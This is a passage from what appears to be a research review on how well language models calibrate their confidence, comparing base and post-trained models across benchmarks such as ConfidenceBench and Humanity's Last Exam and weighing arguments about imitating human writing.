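Base models were also better calibrated than post-trained models in separate tests on multiple-choice questions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compared six base models with their post-trained versions on MMLU, using the probabilities of the option letters. ECE was between 0.04 and 0.10 for the base models and between 0.11 and 0.42 for the post-trained versions in their usual chat format.

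Post-training doesn't always spoil the calibration of sampled answers. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) collected 685,000 long answers to science and maths questions across their experiments. They tested sampling only on post-trained and reasoning models, because base models handled the tasks too poorly. Ten samples per prompt gave well-calibrated confidence, while stated confidence, P(True) and a method based on token probabilities did not.

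Differences in their set-up may explain some of this. On multiple-choice questions, the models judged each option separately as correct or incorrect, so they chose between two classes, and "incorrect" was right for three options out of four. Müller and colleagues also summarised calibration partly by the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins. That correlation could be perfect even if accuracy rose only from 50% to 70% while confidence rose from 0 to 100%. Still, their results count against the claim that post-training or reasoning always breaks semantic calibration.

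### Why reasoning produces underconfidence on maths

Base models were well calibrated on maths problems when they answered at once but underconfident when they reasoned step by step, so maths itself did not cause the underconfidence. With reasoning, for instance, the Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters had calibration errors of 0.20 to 0.23 on competition maths.

According to the theory, training doesn't remove this error because a model usually can't predict, before it starts reasoning, what answer it will reach. It therefore lacks the information needed to make that answer more or less likely from the first token. Reasoning is useful because it can reach answers the model couldn't have given immediately, but this also means that the mechanism behind calibration no longer applies.

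The error goes in this direction because the method takes a vote. Suppose a model solves a grade-school problem correctly in 60% of its attempts and makes a variety of mistakes in the rest. The correct answer will win the vote among 50 samples almost every time. If the model does this on every problem, the winning answers are right nearly 100% of the time, but the semantic confidence is only 60%. That 60% is a good estimate of the chance that one randomly chosen attempt is right, and is too low only as a measure of confidence in the winning answer.

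A model's mistakes sometimes concentrate on the same wrong answers, which can make it overconfident rather than underconfident. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder maths set.

These results are consistent with Yoon and colleagues' finding that reasoning improved stated confidence. A model states its confidence after reasoning, when the alternatives it tried are already in the text, whereas the theory behind semantic calibration concerns what the model can predict before it starts reasoning.

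### Testing whether models can predict their own answers

The theory suggests a more direct test, which is to train a model to predict its own answers and see how well it learns. Nakkiran and colleagues did this with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They sampled 50 answers to each GSM8K question from a base model and reduced each to its final result. They then trained the added weights to produce these results directly from the question, in the same proportions. When the original model reached its answers by reasoning, the trained version had to predict the results without writing out the working.

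The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measured how far the predicted distribution was from the model's actual one on 2,000 questions held back from training. It is zero when two distributions are identical. Here it equals the trained version's logarithmic loss minus the semantic entropy of the original model's answers.

They repeated this for five Qwen2.5 base models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in all three response styles. Models that could predict their own answers well were also well calibrated. The test needs no answer key, so in principle it could indicate poor calibration even when nobody has the correct answers.

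This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from 15 results on one model family and one dataset. Most of the cases with a large KL divergence and a large calibration error involved reasoning, so the correlation may partly reflect other differences between reasoned and direct answers. The most informative case is the 0.5-billion-parameter model answering in full sentences, which had trouble predicting its own answers and was poorly calibrated even though it didn't reason. It also suggests that size can matter indirectly, when a model is too small to predict what it will say.

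### How far this conflicts with Kapoor and colleagues

One paper claims that models must be taught to estimate their confidence, and the other that pre-training already calibrates them. These claims don't necessarily conflict, because the papers measured different things, even when both used sampling.

| | Nakkiran and colleagues | Kapoor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Answer they judged | Most common meaning | Answer from always choosing the likeliest token |
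| Samples per question | 50, at a temperature of 1 | 10, with a top-p of 0.95 |
| Models | Base and post-trained, reported separately | Base and chat, averaged together |
| Questions | Trivia, hard facts and maths | MMLU without its options |
| Calibration | Measured on the raw confidence | Measured after temperature scaling |
| Main measures | Calibration | Calibration and discrimination |

The choice of answer matters because the theory covers only the most likely meaning. Suppose a model gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.3 and divides the other 0.7 among three phrasings of Paris, none above 0.25. If each phrasing starts with a different token, always choosing the most likely token gives "Lyon". Kapoor and colleagues would score Lyon at about 0.3, while the semantic confidence would be 0.7, for Paris. It does not follow from the theory that answers like Lyon, which don't have the model's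 most likely meaning, should be right 30% of the time.

Their top-p setting also tends to make samples agree more than samples from the model's full distribution would. Weighting each sample by its likelihood can exaggerate confidence further, because likely answers already appear more often among the samples. For example, if two one-word answers have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the first would get a weighted score of about 0.94 over many samples. But the weighted scores were close to simple counts in practice, so the weighting probably wasn't a major problem.

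Averaging base and chat models could hide the effect the Apple researchers found. If the base models had a calibration error of 0.03 and the chat models 0.25, the average would be 0.14, which is far from both.

Even so, the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Kapoor and colleagues objected to sampling because of its weak discrimination and the compute it requires, not its calibration, and Nakkiran and colleagues didn't test the other black-box methods. Nakkiran and colleagues' results don't resolve either objection, because a model can satisfy the condition in Theorem 7 without any discrimination, and 50 samples per question take five times as much compute as ten.

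Researchers disagree about where calibration comes from. Kapoor and colleagues doubted that a model could have calibrated confidence without a significant intervention, but the results for base models are strong evidence that one kind of confidence can be calibrated without one. These results are much less useful to someone using a chatbot, because chatbots have been through post-training and often reason before they answer.

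### Familiar questions and sampled answers

The theory predicts calibration only on questions that resemble those in the pre-training text and are presented in a familiar way. Nakkiran and colleagues name TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, as a likely exception. A model that has learned how often each answer appears in ordinary text could be confidently wrong on many of its questions. Other unusual question sets could have the same problem, and four datasets are too few to show how common such exceptions are.

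The finding is also about sampled answers, so it doesn't show that a base model can write down an accurate percentage. The MMLU comparison of six models shows how large the difference can be. The table gives the base models' ECE for three ways of measuring confidence.

| Base model | Probability of option letter | P(True) | Stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.191 | 0.348 |
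| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.027 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.164 | 0.454 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.133 | 0.404 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.021 | 0.456 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.043 | 0.521 |

For P(True) and stated percentages, the researchers asked about each of the four options separately. Only one option in four is correct, so the larger errors in the last column mostly mean that the models stated high confidence in wrong options. The same models assigned fairly accurate probabilities to the option letters. P(True) was well calibrated for three of the six models and much less well calibrated for the other three.

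Pre-training directly trains a model to predict which answer follows a question. The training text presumably contains far fewer examples of someone answering a question and then accurately stating, as a percentage, how likely that answer is to be right. Nakkiran and colleagues leave open whether some kinds of training could also calibrate stated confidence without being designed to.

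## Whether confidence improves as models get stronger

A model can be "stronger" because it is larger than others in its family, because it belongs to a new generation with different data and training methods, or because it reasons for longer before answering. Earlier results mostly concern size. Among the open models of 2024, higher accuracy brought little improvement in confidence estimates for free-text answers, and base models of all sizes were well calibrated when they answered directly. Newer assistants need their own tests, which must distinguish better self-assessment from higher accuracy.

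### How accuracy alone lowers calibration error

A model that gives 100% confidence for every answer has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 1 minus its accuracy, as GPT-4's results on grade-school maths showed. Its ECE therefore falls as it gets more questions right, even if it is no better at identifying its mistakes.

If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE can't exceed the ECE of a model that is always certain and has the same accuracy. A measured ECE is therefore easier to interpret next to that upper limit.

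The Brier score has a similar problem because it can improve with accuracy alone. A model with accuracy a that reports a as its confidence on every question gets a Brier score of a(1 − a), which is 0.24 at 60% accuracy and 0.09 at 90%. A model that scores below a(1 − a) must be giving higher confidence to answers that are more likely to be right.

### Fifteen models on ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 new multiple-choice questions, which they kept private so that developers could not train on them. There were 50 questions in each of four categories:

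- Spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over onto a table.
- Calculations in which one rounding error gives a plausible wrong answer.
- Recall of a particular word in a well-known text, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel.
- "Unknowable" facts, such as the colour of a kiosk on a certain Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026.

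Each model answered every question three times, giving a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. In the prompt, 100 meant certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess. One volunteer also answered all the questions, with internet access and one minute per question.

In the table, the always-certain ECE is 1 minus the accuracy, and the constant-confidence Brier score is a(1 − a).

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Always-certain ECE | Brier score | Constant-confidence Brier score |
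|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.240 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.173 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.295 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.234 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5 High | 75.8% | 0.076 | 0.242 | 0.121 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.091 | 0.279 | 0.131 | 0.201 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.083 | 0.295 | 0.133 | 0.208 |
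| GPT-5 Low | 74.9% | 0.078 | 0.251 | 0.141 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.310 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.255 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.292 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.327 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.306 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.394 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
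| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.422 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.447 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6's expected calibration error (ECE) was less than a third of what it would have been if the model had always stated 100% confidence. Its stated confidences covered the whole range, and its answers were right more often when its confidence was higher. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's ECE was much closer to what it would have been if that model had always stated 100%. Nearly all its confidences were either around 25% or between 80% and 100%, and they had little relation to whether its answers were right.

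The paper counts five models as worse than random guessing because their Brier scores were above the baseline of 0.1875. That baseline is too strict, since a model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every question is perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.21. Compared with always reporting a confidence equal to the model's own accuracy, Claude Opus 4.1 did somewhat better, Gemini 2.5 Pro did about the same, and only Flash-Lite did much worse.

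The human result is a rough guide at best because it comes from one person. The reported figures are also slightly inconsistent. The tester got 88% of the calculations right, 92% of the spatial questions, 56% of the word questions and 28% of the unknowable ones, which averages to 66%, not the reported 70.5%.

### Size, generation and reasoning effort

Larger models had better Brier scores than smaller ones of the same generation in every family. Developers rarely publish the sizes of these models, so "larger" here means a higher product tier, such as Claude Opus rather than Claude Sonnet. ECE did not always improve with size. Opus 4.5 had a higher ECE than Sonnet 4.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a slightly higher one than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

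In the GPT-5 family, the larger model's advantage seems to come from higher accuracy. GPT-5 Standard's Brier score was 35% below its constant-confidence figure, and GPT-5 Nano's was 36% below. Refusals may have helped Nano, which gave no usable answer 18.7% of the time, most often on questions about the wording of copyrighted books. The researchers gave each refusal a random answer and a confidence of 25%, which raises the Brier score much less than a confident mistake does.

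The Claude models give the best evidence that newer generations can be better calibrated, because accuracy can't explain the improvements in two of them. Sonnet 4.6 was slightly less accurate than Sonnet 4.5, but its Brier score improved from 0.183 to 0.145. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, expected calibration error (ECE) halved while accuracy rose by only 1.5 percentage points.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues warn that newer models are not always better calibrated, and their main example is Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which did worse than both Gemini 2.5 models. But Flash-Lite is a smaller tier than Flash, so this comparison mixes size with generation. A cleaner example is the step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, in which ECE rose from 0.124 to 0.141 even though accuracy and the Brier score both improved.

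The researchers ran GPT-5 at three reasoning effort settings. The Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. The low-effort score varied by about 0.016 between runs, so there is some evidence that the score improves from low to standard effort, but none that it improves further at high effort.

### Why these results don't settle the open-ended case

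Kapoor and colleagues' pessimistic 2024 results came from questions without answer options, whereas every ConfidenceBench question has four. A model can compare those options, and the prompt gives 25 as the right confidence for a pure guess. Someone who asks a chatbot a free-text question provides neither the options nor a sensible minimum for confidence.

A model could also achieve much of a good score on this test by recognising the type of question, such as noticing that nobody can know the colour of the kiosk. Someone with the human tester's accuracy in each category would have a Brier score of 0.224 if they reported 66% confidence on every question. Reporting the average accuracy for each category instead would lower the score to 0.157, without any judgement about individual answers.

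Even on unknowable questions, the better models were too cautious. They usually reported 25% confidence but guessed right considerably more often than that. This may be because wrong options that a person invents are easier to spot than they look.

### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of expert-level academic knowledge that more closely matches open-ended use. About three quarters of its 2,500 questions require a short written answer. According to Scale Labs' leaderboard for the test, models give a final answer with an estimate of their confidence, and OpenAI's o3-mini compares the answer with the correct one.

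The leaderboard uses root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error instead of ECE. RMS error squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. If half the answers have a gap of 0.2 and the other half have none, the ECE is 0.10 and the RMS error is 0.14. For a model that is always certain, the RMS error is still essentially 1 minus accuracy.

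The figures below for named models are from Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* article as of May 2026, except those for GPT-5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which are February 2026 figures from *Humanity's Last Exam*. The last two rows are from the December 2026 leaderboard. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy | Always-certain error | Measured RMS error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3 | 91.7 | 79 |
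| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 75.6 | 67 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 68.4 | 49 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 55.7 | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4 | 65.6 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 63.8 | 47 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6 | 59.4 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 53.6 | 51 |
| Most accurate model, December 2026 | 54.8 | 45.2 | 39 |
| Model with the lowest error, December 2026 | 46.5 | 53.5 | 20 |

If Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had claimed certainty on every answer, its error would have doubled on ConfidenceBench but barely increased here. Claude Opus 4.6 also did far worse here than on ConfidenceBench. The prompts and error measures explain part of the difference, but the gap is too wide for either to explain much of it. A model that is well calibrated on one set of questions may therefore not be on another.

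Between GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, the measured error fell by 11 points. The always-certain error fell by almost 13, so higher accuracy could account for the whole improvement.

In August 2025, the most accurate model on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard got 25.3% of the questions right and had a calibration error of 50. By December 2026, the leader had more than doubled that accuracy and had an error of 39. But that error was 86% of what it would have been if the model had always claimed to be certain, compared with 67% for the earlier leader. Another model had an error of 20 with nearly the same accuracy as the later leader, which shows that much better calibration is possible at that level.

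The organisers' choice of questions also makes models look overconfident. They accepted a question for review only if several leading models failed it or, if it was multiple choice, did no better than chance. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence on 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. It is perfectly calibrated on those questions, but a test of only the 100 it got wrong would show 90% confidence and zero accuracy. When the test came out, models had calibration errors above 80% and accuracy below 10%, and this selection must explain some of that. Newer models' errors may be lower partly because those models weren't used to select the questions.

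Mistakes in the answer key would add to the apparent overconfidence. According to the Wikipedia article, FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The organisers partly replicated this finding and now maintain a corrected version, which they updated in September 2026.

Some newer tests reward caution without asking for a probability. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gives separate scores for accuracy and for avoiding hallucination on its factual recall test. These scores can show that a model has become more accurate but no better at avoiding hallucination. They can't show whether the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

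### Confidence before and after answering

Accuracy is easier to rule out as an explanation when both confidence estimates concern the same answers. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked models for their chance of success before they answered, and afterwards asked how likely their answer was to be correct. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models, and the questions covered facts, logic and maths.

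Confidence scores given after answering were usually better than those given before, on both ECE and AUROC. The gains were generally modest and largest on maths, where working through the problem adds the most information. On logic, however, the two closed models had an AUROC of 0.73 before they answered and a lower one afterwards.

*CALIBER* (2026) points out that the two estimates measure different things. The first is the chance that the model will solve the problem, like P(IK), and the second is the chance that one particular answer is correct, like P(True). If a model solves a problem in 60% of its attempts, the best possible forecast before an attempt is 60%. Once the model has written an attempt, the best estimate could be close to 0 or 100%, because the attempt may contain an obvious error or a successful check. Some of the improvement therefore comes from having an answer to examine,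 and would occur even if the model's judgement were no better.

More reasoning can also make confidence worse. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study of multiple-choice questions by Fu and colleagues (2025), whose title states that reasoning makes models more self-confident even when they are wrong. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite evidence from AbstentionBench, a test of whether models decline unanswerable questions, that training for reasoning can make them worse at this. Yoon and colleagues' gains from reasoning came mostly from considering alternatives, so longer reasoning may not bring the same benefit if it only elaborates on one answer or tries to solve a problem with no solution.

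### Entropy calibration and model size

The most systematic study of size measures something different from confidence in an answer. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested whether the uncertainty in a model's own writing matches its errors in predicting human writing. A model is entropy calibrated if these two averages are equal:

average of −log p(text), over text the model writes = average of −log p(text), over text people write

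The left side is the model's entropy and the right side is its log loss. For single-word answers, this is close to ordinary calibration. Suppose a model always gives one answer a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, so its entropy is 0.50 nats. If the first answer is right 80% of the time, the log loss is also 0.50. If it is right only 60% of the time, the log loss is 0.78, so the model is overconfident.

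When generating long texts, models usually err by being too uncertain. A model trains on human text but generates by continuing its own, so one odd word makes the next words less predictable, and these errors accumulate. Entropy per token rises as the generated text gets longer, while the log loss on human text stays flat or falls slightly. Writing becomes incoherent when entropy is too high and repetitive when it is too low.

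To predict how this changes with scale, Cao and colleagues considered a model that goes off course whenever it produces a token it saw only once in training. Suppose a token's frequency is proportional to 1/rank^α, where the most common token has rank 1. After training on m tokens, the chance of producing one of these rare tokens is proportional to

m^(1/α − 1)

For ordinary prose, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and more data barely reduces the error, because it keeps bringing in new rare words. For code, α is about 1.5, which gives an exponent of about −0.33. Reducing the error tenfold would take about a thousand times as much data at that exponent, compared with ten billion times as much at −0.10.

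They compared these predictions with results from four families of base models. The models had from about half a billion to 72 billion parameters and continued Wikipedia passages, stories and computer programs. In the newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the error fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of about −0.13 for prose and −0.35 for code. A model 100 times larger would therefore have about 45% less error on prose and 80% less on code. In the older families, size made almost no difference on prose. The researchers suspect that changes in training data explain why the newer families improve more with size, but most developers don't publish those details.

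Instruction tuning lowered the entropy and raised the log loss, and in the largest models it left the entropy too low. Lowering the sampling temperature also raised the log loss. Cao and colleagues proved that the entropy can in principle be corrected without raising the log loss, if another model can predict how much entropy will follow each candidate token. The procedure takes too much computation to use in practice.

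Measuring entropy calibration doesn't require an answer key. It compares two averages over a whole collection of text, so a model could be well calibrated by this measure while being overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others. The slow improvement on prose is therefore not evidence that larger models are bad at judging their answers. It is also consistent with small base models being well calibrated on short answers, which leave little room for errors to build up.

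### Long agent tasks

Errors can also build up when a model works as an agent, taking many actions and using tools to finish a task. Suppose an agent takes ten steps and is right about each one 95% of the time, with 95% confidence. Each step is perfectly calibrated, but the chance that all ten are right depends on how the errors fall:

- If the errors are independent, 60% of the runs have no errors.
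- If all the errors fall in the same runs, 95% have none.
- If no run ever has more than one error, only 50% have none.

Confidence in individual steps doesn't distinguish these cases. Lin and colleagues therefore propose measuring calibration at several checkpoints during a task, using the agent's confidence that the whole run will succeed. They tested this on four models with tasks of up to 50 steps and found that errors at different steps were linked.

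The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a simple baseline that used only the step number. Combining all the checkpoints also hid overconfidence late in the runs. For example, suppose an agent reports 70% confidence throughout. If 80% of the runs still going at an early checkpoint succeed, but only 60% of those still going at a late one do, the combined figures can look perfectly calibrated. The late reports are still ten points too high, when there is less time to fix a mistake.

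Four models are too few to show whether stronger agents judge their progress better. Greater ability may help less here than on exam questions, because some of the uncertainty comes from unreliable tools and changing environments, which a model can't assess just by examining its own reasoning.

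## Whether imitating human writing can teach calibrated confidence

Kapoor and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024, but they gave a reason for pessimism that would apply to a model of any size. Language models learn by imitating human writing, and people are often badly calibrated. This argument seems to conflict with the Apple results, in which base models that had learned only by imitation gave well-calibrated sampled answers.

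### The argument step by step

Kapoor and colleagues treat pre-training as behaviour cloning, a kind of machine learning in which a program copies recorded human behaviour. They rely on three premises:

1. At best, behaviour cloning produces a model that reproduces the full range of writers in its training text.
2. Most people are poorly calibrated on unfamiliar tasks.
3. Experts did not write all of the training text.

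They conclude that it may be too optimistic to expect calibrated confidence from black-box methods "without a significant intervention".

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that a model which reproduces people's writing reproduces their calibration too. Kapoor and colleagues don't defend this assumption. They accept that pre-training should encourage calibration over individual tokens, regardless of who wrote the text. Their argument must therefore be about a model's confidence that an answer is correct, not its confidence about the next word.

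### How well calibrated people are

A lot of research supports the premise about people. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviewed 70 years of studies that used the same definition of calibration as work on language models. In a common experiment, people chose between two answers to a general knowledge question, such as whether *Playboy* or *Time* had the larger circulation in 1970, and gave the probability that they were right. American military personnel, research staff and British students were all much too confident. People did even worse when asked for a range for an unknown quantity. Ranges that should have missed the true value 2% of the time missed it 20% to 50% of the time.

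Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence*, a report to the US Office of Naval Research, summarises a 1982 update of this review. In a typical study, people were 80% confident on average but got 65% of the questions right. When they claimed to be 100% sure, they were right about 80% of the time. People were more overconfident on harder questions and could be underconfident on easy ones. In a 1962 study, psychologists and students judged whether hospital patients had psychiatric or purely medical problems. On the easy cases, they were right 87% of the time but were 83% confident on average.

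Knowing about overconfidence helped only partly. Eight academic experts on confidence judgements answered general knowledge questions and, on average, largely avoided overconfidence. But their accuracy rose no more steeply with their confidence than that of untrained people. They seem to have lowered their stated confidence without getting better at telling which answers were likely to be wrong. Temperature scaling has a similar effect on a model.

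Weather forecasters are the best-known exception. Lichtenstein and colleagues report US Weather Bureau data on rain forecasts from 1967 and 1968. For the period immediately after each forecast, the stated chance of rain differed from the actual frequency by an average of 0.03. Earlier forecasters had often overstated the chance of rain. Allan Murphy, who studied these forecasts, attributed the improvement to years of practice with probabilities and to the use of real forecasts instead of experimental ones.

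Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found that about a third of their participants used probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before any training. Training helped other participants, but their improvement carried over only modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two more.

*Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) is often cited on overconfidence, but its evidence bears less directly on calibration. Kruger and Dunning asked students to rank themselves against their peers on tests of humour, logic and grammar. Students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. These self-rankings depend on students' beliefs about their peers as well as themselves, and they aren't probabilities that particular answers are correct.

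Part of the effect is statistical. Because self-rankings match test scores imperfectly, people with extreme scores tend to give less extreme estimates of themselves. Kruger and Dunning acknowledged this, but argued that this alone would have produced equally large errors among the best students, whose errors were smaller.

Writers also choose their subjects, unlike people answering a researcher's questions, and someone with no idea when a museum opened seldom writes a page about it. The training text may therefore be more accurate than people's answers in a laboratory, but it will also contain fewer examples of people admitting that they don't know an answer.

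### Copying the confidence of someone who knows more

Imitating human writing would not teach a model calibrated confidence even if every writer were perfectly calibrated, because the writers' confidence reflects what they know rather than what the model knows. A doctor who has seen an X-ray can reasonably write "I'm sure the wrist is broken", but a model that learns to produce the same sentence hasn't seen the X-ray that justified the doctor's confidence.

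Leo Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, argued that imitation in general can miscalibrate a model's confidence when the model and the person it imitates know different things. If an expert rarely asks questions because they already know the relevant facts, a model that imitates them will also rarely ask, even when it doesn't know those facts. It will guess them and then act as confidently as the expert would. A model that knows more than the person it imitates can seem less sure than it should be. Gao suggested giving the model all the information the writer had, but considered this impractical because people leave so much unstated.

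Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, had already given a mathematical version. A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't show how the expert knew.

The model correctly learns that each box has a 50% chance of being the one the expert opens. It also learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize:

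P(prize | the expert opens box 1) = 1

Now the model chooses a box itself. It picks box 1 half the time and box 2 the other half, so it will find the prize half the time. But if it treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, it will predict success with certainty. The correct prediction treats the choice as an intervention, which reveals nothing about where the prize is:

P(prize | the model opens box 1) = 0.5

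Question answering can produce the same mistake. If people who write "The museum opened in 1912" nearly always know the date, a model may learn that such statements are nearly always true. It can then guess "1912" and judge the guess as if an informed person had written it. Repeated sampling would still show the model's uncertainty in the split between the boxes. The error occurs when the model assesses a choice it has already made.

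John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, raised a related concern about fine-tuning in a 2023 talk. His example, as The Decoder reported, was a training question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film. If the model has never learned the answer, *Solo*, training it to give that answer can teach it to make up answers to other questions. Goldberg (2023) set out the argument in more detail. When a model knows the answer, training teaches it to recall what it knows. When it doesn't, it may just memorise that answer, but if it learns anything more general, it learns to answer without knowing. The people who write the examples can't prevent this because they don't know which facts the model has learned.

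A model that learns from examples to always answer doesn't learn when to write "I don't know", but its sampled answers can still be calibrated. When it doesn't know the film's name, it can spread its probability over several plausible titles. Nakkiran and colleagues' Mistral comparison is consistent with this, because the version trained on example responses was better calibrated than the one trained on preferences.

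### When many writers make the same mistake

Pre-training rewards a model for predicting what people write, whether or not it is true. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, called a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if it is likely under the distribution of text a model learns from. Suppose 80% of writers who discuss the effects of cracking one's knuckles say it causes arthritis. A model that predicts their text perfectly will give that claim a probability of 0.8, although it is false. The model's confidence matches how often people make the claim, not how likely it is to be true.

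To test for this, the researchers wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models were generally less truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that you can't see anything in it, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck.

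One would expect that trend if larger models imitate people better, but the scoring also contributed to it. An answer such as "No comment" counted as truthful, and smaller models gave less informative answers. The trend persisted when models chose between supplied answers, so evasiveness can't explain all of it. These models are now very old, so the results provide little evidence about how truthful current assistants are.

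The results also don't show how often imitative falsehoods occur on ordinary questions, because the researchers chose questions that would cause them and discarded some that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. Lichtenstein and colleagues had warned about a similar problem in tests of people. Participants can't be well calibrated on an experiment that includes too many "deceptive" questions, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia.

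A model may also learn that some writers are more reliable than others. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that truthful writers share features that a model can recognise and use. An encyclopaedia entry and a forum post about superstition might then lead the same model to give different answers. Before a model wrote anything, the researchers could predict from its internal activity whether its answer would be truthful. Training a model on one set of facts also made it more truthful on unrelated topics.

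These results weaken the claim that a model must repeat the most popular answer. But recognising reliable writers helps a model only if some of them have the answer right. If the encyclopaedia and the forum make the same mistake, a model that imitates either will make it too.

### What the training loss rewards

The main reply to Kapoor and colleagues is that a model's probabilities can be calibrated even when none of the writers are. Suppose 100 people write about when a museum opened, and all of them say they are certain. Seventy correctly write "1912" and thirty write "1913". A model that matches this text gives "1912" a probability of 0.7, so a sampled answer is right 70% of the time. But the model follows every answer with "I'm certain", because every writer did.

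Suppose 70% of writers date an event to 1912, 30% give another year, and all of them say they are certain. Pre-training would penalise the model for being as sure of the date as each writer is. If it gave the two years probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, its average logarithmic loss on the date would be about 0.61 nats. If it gave them 0.99 and 0.01, the loss would rise to about 1.39 nats. Pre-training would not penalise it for predicting the words "I'm certain", because they do come next in the training text.

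This doesn't yet show that the model's confidence in its most common answer matches how often that answer is right, which depends on why the model is uncertain. The table applies the example to many questions, with every writer still claiming certainty. In the last row, the writers always know the date but the model can't recall it exactly, so it gives one date a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3. I assume those probabilities match how often each date is right.

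| Situation | Writers who are right | One sampled answer is right | Confidence in most common answer | Most common answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers split 70/30 on every question, and the majority is right | 70% | 70% | 70% | 100% |
| Writers all agree on each question, but share a mistake on 30% of questions | 70% | 70% | 100% | 70% |
| Writers are always right, but the model's memory is imperfect | 100% | 58% | 70% | 70% |

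The same share of writers is right in the first two rows, but the model is underconfident in its most common answer in one and overconfident in the other. Its confidence matches its accuracy only in the last row. The loss theorem in the Apple paper, which links calibration to a training loss that can't easily be improved, treats the answer in the text as correct, so it supports calibration against the truth only to the extent that the text is right.

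The last row probably fits most trivia best. Writers usually agree on when a museum opened, and a model is unsure mainly because it has seen the date only a few times. In that case, the writers' certainty doesn't have to make the model's answer probabilities too high. Gao's concern still applies to the words "I'm certain", which were true of the writers but not of the model.

### How pooling can beat the best writer

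In the first row, choosing the most common answer gets every question right even though 30% of the writers are wrong. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studies this effect and proves that if a random expert from a group answers each question, a model that perfectly imitates the data reproduces the average of the experts. Sampling from that average can't outperform the best expert, but lowering the temperature can, because it works like a majority vote and removes mistakes that the experts don't share.

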